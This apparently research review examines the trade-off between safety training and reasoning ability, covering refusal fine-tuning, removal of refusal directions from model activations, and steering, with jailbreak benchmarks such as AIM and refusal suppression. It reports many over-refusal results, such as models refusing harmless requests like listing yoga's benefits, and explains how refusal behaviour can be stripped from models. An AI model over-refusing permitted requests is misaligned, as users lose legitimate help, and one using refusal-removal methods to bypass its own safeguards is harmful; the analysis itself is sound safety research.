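Rewriting the training data recovered 30 points of average accuracy for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, far more than chance could explain. R1-ACT is the fairest comparison because its original and rewritten data produced equally safe models. For DirectRefusal, the rewritten data produced a slightly less safe model, mostly on WildJailbreak, a set of 250 jailbreaks, where safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. For STAR-1, rewriting raised MATH-500 accuracy by ten points but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 3.4 points, and because MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, chance doesn't explain that drop either.

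Even with rewritten data, the model lost between 9 and 16 points. But part of the loss in every row may come from answers that were unfinished or not in the expected form. The R1-ACT model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10% because most questions have ten options. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B chat model scored 60.4% on GSM8K in this experiment, while Niu and colleagues measured 81.7%.

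Xie and colleagues also tested whether the loss grows as a model moves away from its original way of writing. They compared each trained model's MATH-500 solutions with those of the original model, using two measures of shared wording and two of similar meaning. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they fixed the number at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, similarity mostly increased and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

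The second experiment is stronger because it separates the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. But the similarity scores are weak evidence of a cause, because they compare solutions written after training, and a model that has started to write short, wrong solutions will differ from the original for that reason. Rewriting may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's one-sentence thoughts, so the gain could come from length as well as style. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If these are two runs of the same training, differences of ten points between single runs mean little.

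### Length, style and source

*ThinkSafe* provides a cleaner test of the effect of response length. It had each model write its own safety data, with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and then trained the model on that data with LoRA. In one version, it deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. This deletion lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's average accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1% and raised the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals from 19.1% to 33.7%. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 42.0%, but the combined rate also dropped slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

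Models may not need long reasoning to be safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did, while training directly on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 helped little. Including reasoning in the refusals may therefore protect the model's other abilities more than it teaches the model to refuse.

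The source of the training text can matter more than its length. In another *ThinkSafe* experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B were each trained on safety data generated by the other. Both lost accuracy, and the Qwen model lost 22.6 points. Some of Qwen's loss may come from imitating a weaker model, because the data included answers to harmless requests and the DeepSeek model started with lower scores.

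Token-level measurements suggest why training on a model's own text does less damage. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, and the gap shrank after about thirty. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that, in a similar setup, about 8% of tokens carry 80% of the training signal, and that style changes in the remaining tokens can harm general ability.

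Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every token the same weight. In a 500-token refusal, the first thirty tokens make up only 6% of the text, so most of the training goes into later wording that has little to do with whether the model refuses. The model learns little from this wording if it wrote the refusal itself, because it already gives the wording a high probability. If another model wrote the refusal, SFT also teaches that model's style.

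### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Huang and colleagues tested only SFT and noted that their findings might not carry over to reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* describes a reinforcement learning method. After a short supervised warm-up on 100 examples, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4o scores responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The training also includes maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

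The method also adjusts the safety update when it conflicts with reasoning. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, training uses

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

in place of g_s. Suppose g_r is (0, 1). A safety gradient of (3, 2) does not conflict with it and stays the same, while (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). The adjusted step can't worsen reasoning on the sampled problems if it is small enough. Real steps have a definite size, and a few sampled problems don't represent every use of reasoning, so this is weaker than a guarantee that the model keeps its general ability.

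The results for three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models are:

| Model size | Average on five general tests | Share of WildJailbreak prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% → 47.4% | 56.0% → 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% → 64.8% | 53.2% → 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% → 73.8% | 56.0% → 100.0% |

All three changes in the averages are well within the range expected by chance. AIME counts for a fifth of each average, so the difference between two averages has a margin of error of nearly six points if the models answered each question once. A real loss of three or four points could therefore go unnoticed. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66 of 166 problems before training and 56 after, which could be a real decline or chance.

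The same margin makes it hard to tell which part of the method helps. Without the gradient adjustment, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 56, and its MATH-500 score was 2.5 points lower. Reinforcement learning with a single safety score lowered the model's general average by 3.8 points, about as much as SFT on STAR-1 did (4.0 points). Sampling the model's own responses may therefore not be enough to protect its accuracy.

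The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. After training, its reasoning correctly identified the danger in 73.0% of its responses to a set of risky prompts, up from 38.0%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If they used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, that small loss is probably not due to chance, which counts against the paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

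A larger drawback of refusal training is that the model refuses more harmless requests. On three tests of over-refusal, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts before training and 47.7% after it. Training on additional harmless examples reduced this to 22.3%. The model in the table above is the one that refused 47.7%, as its safety scores show. It could still solve maths problems, but it would have been less useful to many users with innocent questions.

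### Training runs with no measurable loss

Fu and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, fully fine-tuning five models on prompts from SafeChain. They compared training on SafeChain's original responses, training on responses each model had written itself (the *ThinkSafe* method), and their own method, OPSA. In OPSA, the model writes a response during training, and a frozen copy of the model reads the same response with an added safety instruction. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on five maths, science and programming tests, followed by the average share of harmful answers on three safety tests.

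| Model | Before | SafeChain | Self-written data | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% / 65.9% | 39.0% / 46.7% | 44.3% / 19.0% | 48.0% / 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% / 49.2% | 66.3% / 40.5% | 67.8% / 13.8% | 72.0% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% / 27.3% | 84.3% / 34.0% | 83.3% / 1.1% | 86.6% / 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% / 73.3% | 59.8% / 51.1% | 57.6% / 42.0% | 60.9% / 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% / 54.8% | 69.5% / 34.4% | 71.1% / 10.0% | 71.8% / 8.8% |

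Differences of less than about three points could be chance. By that standard, OPSA made four of the five models much safer without measurably reducing their accuracy, and only Qwen3-0.6B clearly became less accurate. SafeChain also left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged, but the model gave more harmful answers than before, so this result doesn't show that a model can be made safer without losing accuracy. OPSA's apparent gain on Qwen3-8B comes from the two programming tests, while the model's maths and science scores fell by about one point on average. OPSA also increased over-refusal. In one test, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen3-1.7B refused rose from zero to 20.8%.

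*ThinkSafe* includes a result without that problem. After Qwen3-4B trained on its own safety data, its harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. Its average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and none of its four reasoning scores fell. This run used LoRA, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, 2025) found largely avoids the loss of reasoning accuracy, even when the model is trained on DirectRefusal.

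Both groups gave the models eight attempts at each maths and science question, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 30 AIME problems, never solves another ten, and solves each of the rest half the time. If it took the test twice with one attempt per problem, its two scores could differ by 15 points. With eight attempts per problem, they would rarely differ by more than five. The extra attempts reduce this random variation, but they don't make 30 problems representative of mathematics.

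Apparent gains in accuracy can also be misleading. In *ThinkSafe*, DirectRefusal raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 76.1% to 78.0%, but the whole gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 50.7% to 59.4%. Fu and colleagues measured 58.8% on GPQA for the same model before any safety training, so the low starting score in *ThinkSafe* probably reflects the test set-up. DirectRefusal may have changed how the model presented its answers more than how well it reasoned. The same training raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 37.6%.

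Huang and colleagues wrote that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results support this for the two datasets and the training method they used, but in the runs on Qwen3-4B and several of the OPSA runs, safety improved greatly without a measurable loss of reasoning. The loss depends heavily on who wrote the training examples and whether they contain reasoning. It also seems to depend on model size, since Qwen3-0.6B lost seven points even when trained on text it had written itself, while Qwen3-8B lost less than one. The most common remaining side effect is over-refusal, which maths and science tests hardly measure.

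## Removing refusal from trained models as a test of separability

If a model's refusals depend on one internal direction, and its general ability depends little on that direction, deleting it should remove the refusals and leave test scores about the same. Researchers have done this to many open chat models, and scores on knowledge and mathematics usually fell by a point or less. Scores fell much more for reasoning models and at least one small chat model. An unchanged score is also weaker evidence of separability than it seems, because deleting a random direction usually leaves the score unchanged too.

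### What removal tests

Suppose some part of the network reads an activation x through a set of weights w, so that it receives the number w·x. Removing the refusal direction v, a vector of length one, changes that number by

$$-(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$$

The term w·v is how strongly this part of the network responds to the direction, and v·x is how much of the direction the activation contains. Take v = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). Removing the direction leaves the input to a part with weights (0, 2) at 8, but lowers the input to a part with weights (1, 2) from 11 to 8.

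A model's mathematical ability could survive the removal of the refusal direction either because the parts of the network that do mathematics do not use the direction, or because the model's activations on maths problems have almost no component along it. The test score would be the same in both cases, but only the first means that refusal and mathematics are separate in the network itself.

Removing a single direction also usually takes little away from a model's activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random one in six chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores by between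 −2.1 and +0.7 points, and removing a random direction changed them by between −0.6 and +0.5. By this measure, removing the refusal direction did about as little harm as removing an arbitrary one. Separability predicts this result, but the test is easy to pass because removing even a random direction has little effect.

### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran this test on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction whose removal greatly reduced refusals. The table shows scores, as percentages, before and after removal for the largest model in each family. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that have a popular but false answer.

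| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

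Apart from TruthfulQA, nearly all the scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original models. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a common-sense test.

For GSM8K this is a lenient standard. With 1,319 questions, the 99% interval around a score of 50% extends about 3.5 points either way, so a model could lose three points and still pass. Looking at all 13 models together is more informative. In 39 comparisons on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, the score fell in 28, rose in ten and stayed the same in one, and the average change was a loss of half a point. Removal therefore probably lowers scores slightly, but by too little to detect in most models individually.

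The tests also ran without chat templates, following the practice of a public leaderboard. This is fair for comparing a model before and after refusal is removed, but the tests don't cover the conversational format that chat models normally use.

The losses were small partly because the researchers accepted only directions whose removal hardly changed the first token of answers to harmless instructions. They found such a direction in each of the 13 models, and they describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find one. Some models may not have one. When Nguyen and colleagues searched Gemma 3 4B, the direction they found had a KL divergence of 5.6 nats on this kind of check, more than fifty times the limit used in 2024. Removing it took away much of the model's ordinary behaviour along with its refusals, so they left the model out of their analysis.

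### Why TruthfulQA falls

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points (3.2 on average). If rises and falls were equally likely, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes categories close to the subject of refusal, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct rejected the premise and answered that there was no conclusive evidence of alien ships. Without the refusal direction, its answer acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth, such as fear of panic. Removing the direction probably didn't reduce the model's knowledge about UFOs, but it made the model more likely to go along with the question.

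An earlier study found a similar drop in TruthfulQA scores after a model was fine-tuned to stop refusing. The drop therefore seems to accompany the loss of refusal regardless of the method used. This supports the idea that TruthfulQA partly measures a refusal-like behaviour.

Refusal and truthfulness may also be more closely linked. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that some components of a model carry information about both refusal and hallucination. But in that paper, training for factual accuracy tended to weaken refusal, whereas here refusal and truthfulness fell together, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the result. Comparing the TruthfulQA questions on conspiracies with those on neutral subjects would help identify what changed. A drop only on the conspiracy questions would suggest a change in the model's willingness to challenge the user, while an equal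 drop on both would suggest a broader loss of accuracy.

### Removal compared with fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues also compared how three ways of removing refusal from Llama 3 8B Instruct affected its loss: deleting the direction, subtracting a fixed amount of it at a single layer, and fine-tuning with LoRA on answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. All three removed nearly all refusals. The table gives the loss in nats per token, with the change from the original model in brackets.

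| Version of the model | The Pile | Alpaca | The original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 2.362 (+0.014) | 1.944 (+0.032) | 0.213 (+0.018) |
| Fixed amount subtracted | 2.469 (+0.121) | 1.912 (0.000) | 0.441 (+0.246) |
| Fine-tuned | 2.382 (+0.034) | 1.626 (−0.286) | 0.273 (+0.078) |

Fine-tuning looks best by a wide margin on Alpaca, where perplexity was 25% lower than the original model's, probably because Mistral's style resembles Alpaca's. But it raised loss more than twice as much as removing the direction did on the Pile, and more than four times as much on the model's own answers.

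Subtracting a fixed amount shows even more clearly that loss on Alpaca can miss an edit's effects. It left the Alpaca loss unchanged to three decimal places but more than doubled the loss on the model's own answers. Pan and colleagues, who also describe their edit as a fixed subtraction, measured perplexity only on Alpaca, so the small changes they found don't rule out larger ones in how the model writes.

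Subtracting a fixed amount along the refusal direction moves harmless prompts further than removing the direction does. Suppose harmful prompts average 5 along the direction and harmless ones average 1. Subtracting 4 from everything brings the harmful prompts to 1 but pushes the harmless ones to −3, a value that seldom occurs in the unedited model. Removing the direction sets both to 0, which is close to where the harmless prompts began. In the 13 models, removal raised the loss on a model's own answers by 0.003 to 0.068 nats, and subtraction raised it by 0.10 to 0.60. Confining a change to one direction therefore does not guarantee that it does little damage. The fixed subtraction also did worse than fine-tuning on both of the texts that don't favour Mistral's style.

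Removal did better than fine-tuning in this comparison, but the comparison covers only one model and one fine-tuning run, and it includes no test scores for the fine-tuned version. Training on another model's answers is bound to change a model's style, and that alone raises the loss on its own earlier answers. Fine-tuning on text in the model's own style might have damaged the model less, as it did in several experiments on refusal training.

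### Models that lose more

Later work found larger losses in models that reason before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised in 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi removed refusal directions from four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They tested each model on AIME 2025, GPQA and BBEH Mini (a collection of hard reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. AIME has too few questions for a single result to mean much, but ten falls out of twelve are unlikely to be chance.

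Some of the loss may come from reasoning that never reaches an answer. On requests the four models had originally refused, the share of unfinished reasoning rose in every model, from 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%. With a different choice of direction, it reached 40% in GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning sometimes looped or turned into gibberish. The lower rates are too small to explain a relative loss of 20 or 30%, unless unfinished reasoning is much more common on hard problems.

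Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models, but small errors building up over many steps would produce the same pattern. They also selected directions differently, looking for a strong effect on refusal and for coherent, complete answers, which is a looser requirement than almost no change on harmless instructions. It is therefore hard to say how much of the extra loss comes from the models and how much from the choice of direction.

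The same doubt applies to the most striking result so far. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) compares a full removal, which acts on every component of the network up to a chosen layer, with a narrow one that acts on fewer than half of those components and about half of the dimensions. The narrow removal keeps most of the effect on refusal. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points for the two tests and in perplexity for the Pile.

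| Model | MMLU, full | MMLU, narrow | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, narrow | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-Mini | −22.44 | −1.98 | −28.13 | −1.36 | +2.593 | +0.113 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.54 | −0.60 | −1.59 | −2.96 | +0.267 | +0.233 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.73 | −0.27 | +0.08 | +0.38 | +0.023 | −0.021 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.24 | −0.99 | −0.76 | −0.99 | +0.027 | +0.017 |

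Full removal lowered Phi4-Mini's score from 72.4% to 49.9% on MMLU and from 86.7% to 58.5% on GSM8K. The models wrote out their answers in these tests, so some of the drop could come from incorrectly formatted answers. But perplexity on the Pile also rose by 27%, which suggests general damage.

In the other three models the losses were small, though not always zero. Siu and colleagues used nearly 14,000 MMLU questions, enough that the drops of 1.5 points in Gemma and 1.2 points in Mistral are probably real. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 0.4%, so perplexity alone would have given little sign of its drop on MMLU.

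The narrow removal lowered Phi4-Mini's MMLU score by about two points, compared with 22 for the full removal, so refusal in this model is at least partly separable from general ability. The full removal must have disturbed something else that shares the same direction in other components or dimensions. Siu and colleagues chose the direction by its effect on refusal alone, so a search that also checked harmless prompts might have found a less damaging one. How separable refusal appears therefore depends on the edit as well as the model.

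### Abilities that standard tests miss

MMLU scores can stay level while another behaviour disappears. Nguyen and colleagues inserted words at the start of some of their models' answers, then asked the models whether they had meant to say what they said. Llama 3.1 8B said it had meant its answer 27.6 percentage points more often when the answer contained no inserted words. After removal of the refusal direction, the difference was −0.1 points and MMLU was half a point higher. Models often gave safety as their reason for saying they hadn't meant an answer, so part of the lost behaviour was refusal in another form. That doesn't explain the control result in Qwen3-14B, where the difference fell from 41.8 points to an average of −3.1 after removal of random directions, while MMLU again changed by less than a point.

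Refusal also covers several behaviours. A good assistant declines requests that are incomplete, depend on unknowable facts or treat it as a person, for reasons that have little to do with danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of such requests after the direction for safety refusals was removed. The different kinds of refusal had distinct directions, but these shared a large common part. Removing the common part could make a model worse at declining questions it can't answer, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure this.

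The overlap is only partial, however. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reports that after a direction for needless refusals was removed, models answered more of the harmless requests that only looked dangerous and still refused harmful ones. Their general test scores changed by less than one point.

The strongest objection to separability is that a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse a harmful request, and *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) counts this recognition as part of general ability. This view fits a finding by Arditi and colleagues. In the four pretrained models they checked, the refusal direction was already active on harmful prompts and mostly inactive on harmless ones, before any refusal training. Safety training seems to have connected this existing representation to refusal. Removing the direction might therefore weaken a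 model's ability to recognise harm, which MMLU, ARC and GSM8K don't test but which matters for tasks such as moderating a forum.

Experiments on weights support the same conclusion. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. It then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along those directions. The safety directions preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and also more of the harmfulness, than random directions that kept an equally large part of the update. They appear to be directions in which any training has a strong effect. This is compatible with the results on activations, because a model could use the same weights for many purposes and still represent refusal along one activation direction. But it suggests that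 a small loss of general ability from editing activations is a poor guide to the loss from changing weights.

### Adding refusal and the cost of the original training

Even if removing the refusal direction v causes little loss of ability, adding it to make a model safer may do more damage. For a part of the network with input weights w and activation x, removing v changes the input by −(w·v)(v·x), which is small whenever a prompt contains little of the direction. Adding an amount c of v changes the input by c(w·v), whatever the prompt contains. If the parts that do mathematics are sensitive to v, but maths problems hardly ever contain it, removing v will have little effect on mathematical ability, while adding it can impair that ability. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction, models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga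 on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The effects of weaker steering on ability and safety have to be measured separately.

Removing refusal with little loss of ability also doesn't show that the original safety training left ability intact. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test before refusal training and 65% after it, because training disturbed weights unrelated to the refusal direction. If removing the direction leaves the score at 65%, comparing the finished model before and after removal won't reveal the five percentage points lost in training.

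If a model scores higher on a test after refusal is removed, refusal may have been lowering the score. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an unusual case of this. The researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The unmodified model reported one in 10.8% of these trials and in none of the control trials, where nothing was injected. With the refusal direction removed, it reported one in 63.8% of injection trials and 7.3% of controls. The share of injection trials in which it also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

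The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would reduce its willingness to report them more than its ability to detect them. The pretrained model couldn't tell whether a thought was present, since it claimed to detect one about 40% of the time either way. Later training gave the model this ability, but refusal then kept it from reporting most of what it detected.

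## Steering a model towards refusal compared with fine-tuning it

Steering can make a model refuse more often, but fine-tuning did better in the most direct comparison so far. Guan and colleagues applied DPO and three kinds of steering to the same models with the same safety data. DPO stopped nearly all attempts using two jailbreak methods and changed general test scores very little. Two of the steering methods preserved test scores just as well but had almost no effect on safety. The third, flow-based steering, improved safety moderately but made one small model much worse on a knowledge test. Other researchers have tried to reduce steering's side effects by steering only on harmful requests or by writing a safety direction into the weights. They have mostly compared these methods with other ways of steering or patching a model, so it is unclear how these methods compare with fine-tuning.

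### Why a small push should cost little

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) examine how the effects of steering depend on the length, r, of the vector added to a model's activations. They conclude that when r is small, safety rises in proportion to r, while helpfulness falls in proportion to r². If so, weak steering improves safety more than it reduces helpfulness, but the loss overtakes the gain as r grows.

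Their argument makes three assumptions. Steering changes the model's final activation by a vector of length λr, where λ is a constant. On a harmful request, this change raises the score of every safe next token, such as "Sorry", relative to every unsafe one, such as "Sure", by at least Δλr. On an unrelated question, the change raises or lowers the scores of the most likely tokens at random, whether they are right or wrong.

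A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so steering multiplies the odds of a safe answer by at least e^(Δλr). Wolf and colleagues measure safety as B, the probability of a safe answer minus that of a harmful one. If the odds of a safe answer are o to 1, then B is (o − 1)/(o + 1), which equals tanh(½ log o). With B₀ for the value before steering, this gives

$$B(r)\;\ge\;\tanh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda r+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\Big)$$

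The theorem leaves out the ½, but the proof includes it. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens as it approaches 1, so safety rises steadily at first and then levels off.

For helpfulness, suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers. Steering raises the score of one by x, relative to the right answer, and lowers the other by x. This multiplies their combined weight by (e^x + e^(−x))/2, which is about 1 + x²/2. The rise and the fall cancel except for the squared term, and x is proportional to r, so the loss grows with r². The general bound on the probability of the right answer is

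$$P(r)\;\le\;\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,a\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2r^2\big)}$$

Here P₀ is the probability before steering, k measures the size of the random changes, and a is a constant of at most 0.5.

We can estimate where further steering stops being worthwhile by treating both bounds as exact and setting a to 1, so that helpfulness starts at its true value. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests and assigns right answers a probability of 80%, with Δλ = 1 and k = 0.5.

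| Length r | Harmful requests refused | Probability of the right answer | Safety gained in this step | Ability lost in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 78.0% | 23.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.7% | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 65.3% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57.1% | 2.9 | 8.2 |

If a point of safety is worth a point of ability, making the steering vector longer than about 2.4 loses more than it gains. At that length, the model refuses 92% of harmful requests and gives right answers a probability of 70%. For a model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests, the limit is about 0.7, because it has little safety left to gain. Most finished chat models are closer to the second case on plain requests, though not on jailbreaks.

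The theorem about helpfulness proves less than the example suggests. With a at its highest possible value of 0.5, the bound starts at 89% for this model, above its true 80%. It doesn't fall below 80% until r reaches about 2.8, so it doesn't show that shorter vectors do any harm. The quadratic loss also depends on the assumption of randomness. On any single question, steering can help or hurt in proportion to r, and these effects cancel only if they are as often good as bad. Steering towards refusal makes one kind of wrong answer, refusal, more likely, so the loss could be linear in r from the start on a task where the model writes freely.

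Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by steering the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. Safety followed the predicted curve. On 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects, the probability of the right answer was highest with almost no steering and fell slowly at first as steering increased. A steering vector of length 2.5 was enough to make the pretrained model's answers mostly safe and the chat model's mostly unsafe, with a fairly small loss of helpfulness.

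These results support the shape of the curves more than the explanation for them. The researchers fitted the constants to the data, and the fitted values of Δλ (0.5 to 3) were mostly higher than the values they measured directly from activations (0.1 to 0.4). For harmful instructions, they always took the model's most probable token, so the response to each instruction switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other. The smooth curve comes from averaging over 100 instructions, for which the switch happened at different lengths of the steering vector.

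The paper also points to similar trends in an Anthropic experiment on social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, which steered the model using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Neither study examines how much general ability a model loses through fine-tuning, but Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better because it makes many small changes that can take several behaviours into account, while steering makes one large change that disturbs unrelated behaviours at random.

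### Four methods on the same data

Guan and colleagues tested this more directly on three chat models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B). They used 5,406 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO, and for the steering methods they used the same pairs to measure how activations for safe and unsafe responses differ.

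Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes as its direction the difference between the average last-token activations of safe and unsafe responses. Probe-based steering takes its direction from the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Both methods add a vector of length one at a single layer while the model runs. Flow-based steering trains a small neural network to move activations from the unsafe group towards the safe one in three steps. The size and direction of the change depend on the activation, so this method is less restricted than steering along a single direction.

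The table shows percentages averaged over the three models. The AIM jailbreak prompts the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression prompts it to avoid the usual wording of a refusal.

| | Original | DPO | CAA | Probe | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AIM | 41.1 | 2.7 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| ASR, refusal suppression | 28.8 | 1.7 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| Over-refusal | 20.5 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 28.1 |
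| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 61.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.7 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

CAA and probe-based steering changed the two attack success rates by less than half a point, so their excellent test scores aren't evidence that directional interventions preserve ability better than fine-tuning. An intervention that did nothing would have scored just as well. Flow-based steering reduced the rates by 10 and 9 points, compared with 38 and 27 for DPO. It also caused slightly more over-refusal and a larger loss on MMLU than DPO did.

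The averages combine very different results from the three models. Under flow-based steering, Qwen2.5 1.5B's MMLU score fell from 57.6% to 43.2%, while the other two models' scores rose slightly. The same model accounted for most of the over-refusal after DPO, with its rate rising from 47.6% to 69.2%. On Llama, DPO reduced both attack success rates to zero, and over-refusal fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. Llama's MMLU score also fell by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

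### How far the comparison can be trusted

The tests were small. Scores for individual models differ by multiples of 0.2 points on MMLU, 0.5 on GSM8K and 2 on HumanEval, which is consistent with tests of 500, 200 and 50 questions. The 14-point drop on MMLU is much too large to be sampling error. But DPO's apparent loss on HumanEval is five problems out of 150 across the three models, which could easily be chance.

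The apparent gain from flow-based steering on HumanEval comes from Qwen2.5 14B, which solved 47 problems with steering and 38 without. This probably isn't a gain in programming ability. The same model's score rose from 76% to 92% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which suggests that it had been losing points for the form of its answers.

Guan and colleagues compared steering with DPO that used LoRA matrices of rank 16, so their result may not hold for full fine-tuning. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Using LoRA may therefore explain part of DPO's good result in the comparison with steering.

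However, steering may have performed worse because its strength was fixed. The researchers picked each model's layer in a small trial but set the length of the CAA and probe vectors to 1 throughout. Others tune the strength. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, chooses it on validation data to get as many refusals as possible without badly damaging the meaning of the responses.

An appendix tests whether steering strength was the problem, using 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones at several layers and strengths. For CAA, the best of 20 settings on the smallest model lowered attack success from 60.6% to 51.4%. On Llama, stronger steering raised attack success. At layer 16, a vector of length 4 raised it from 38.8% to 61.8% and reduced over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%, so the direction evidently pointed away from refusal. One possible reason is that the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are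 often not refusals, so the direction that separates safe from unsafe text would not be the one that separates refusing from complying.

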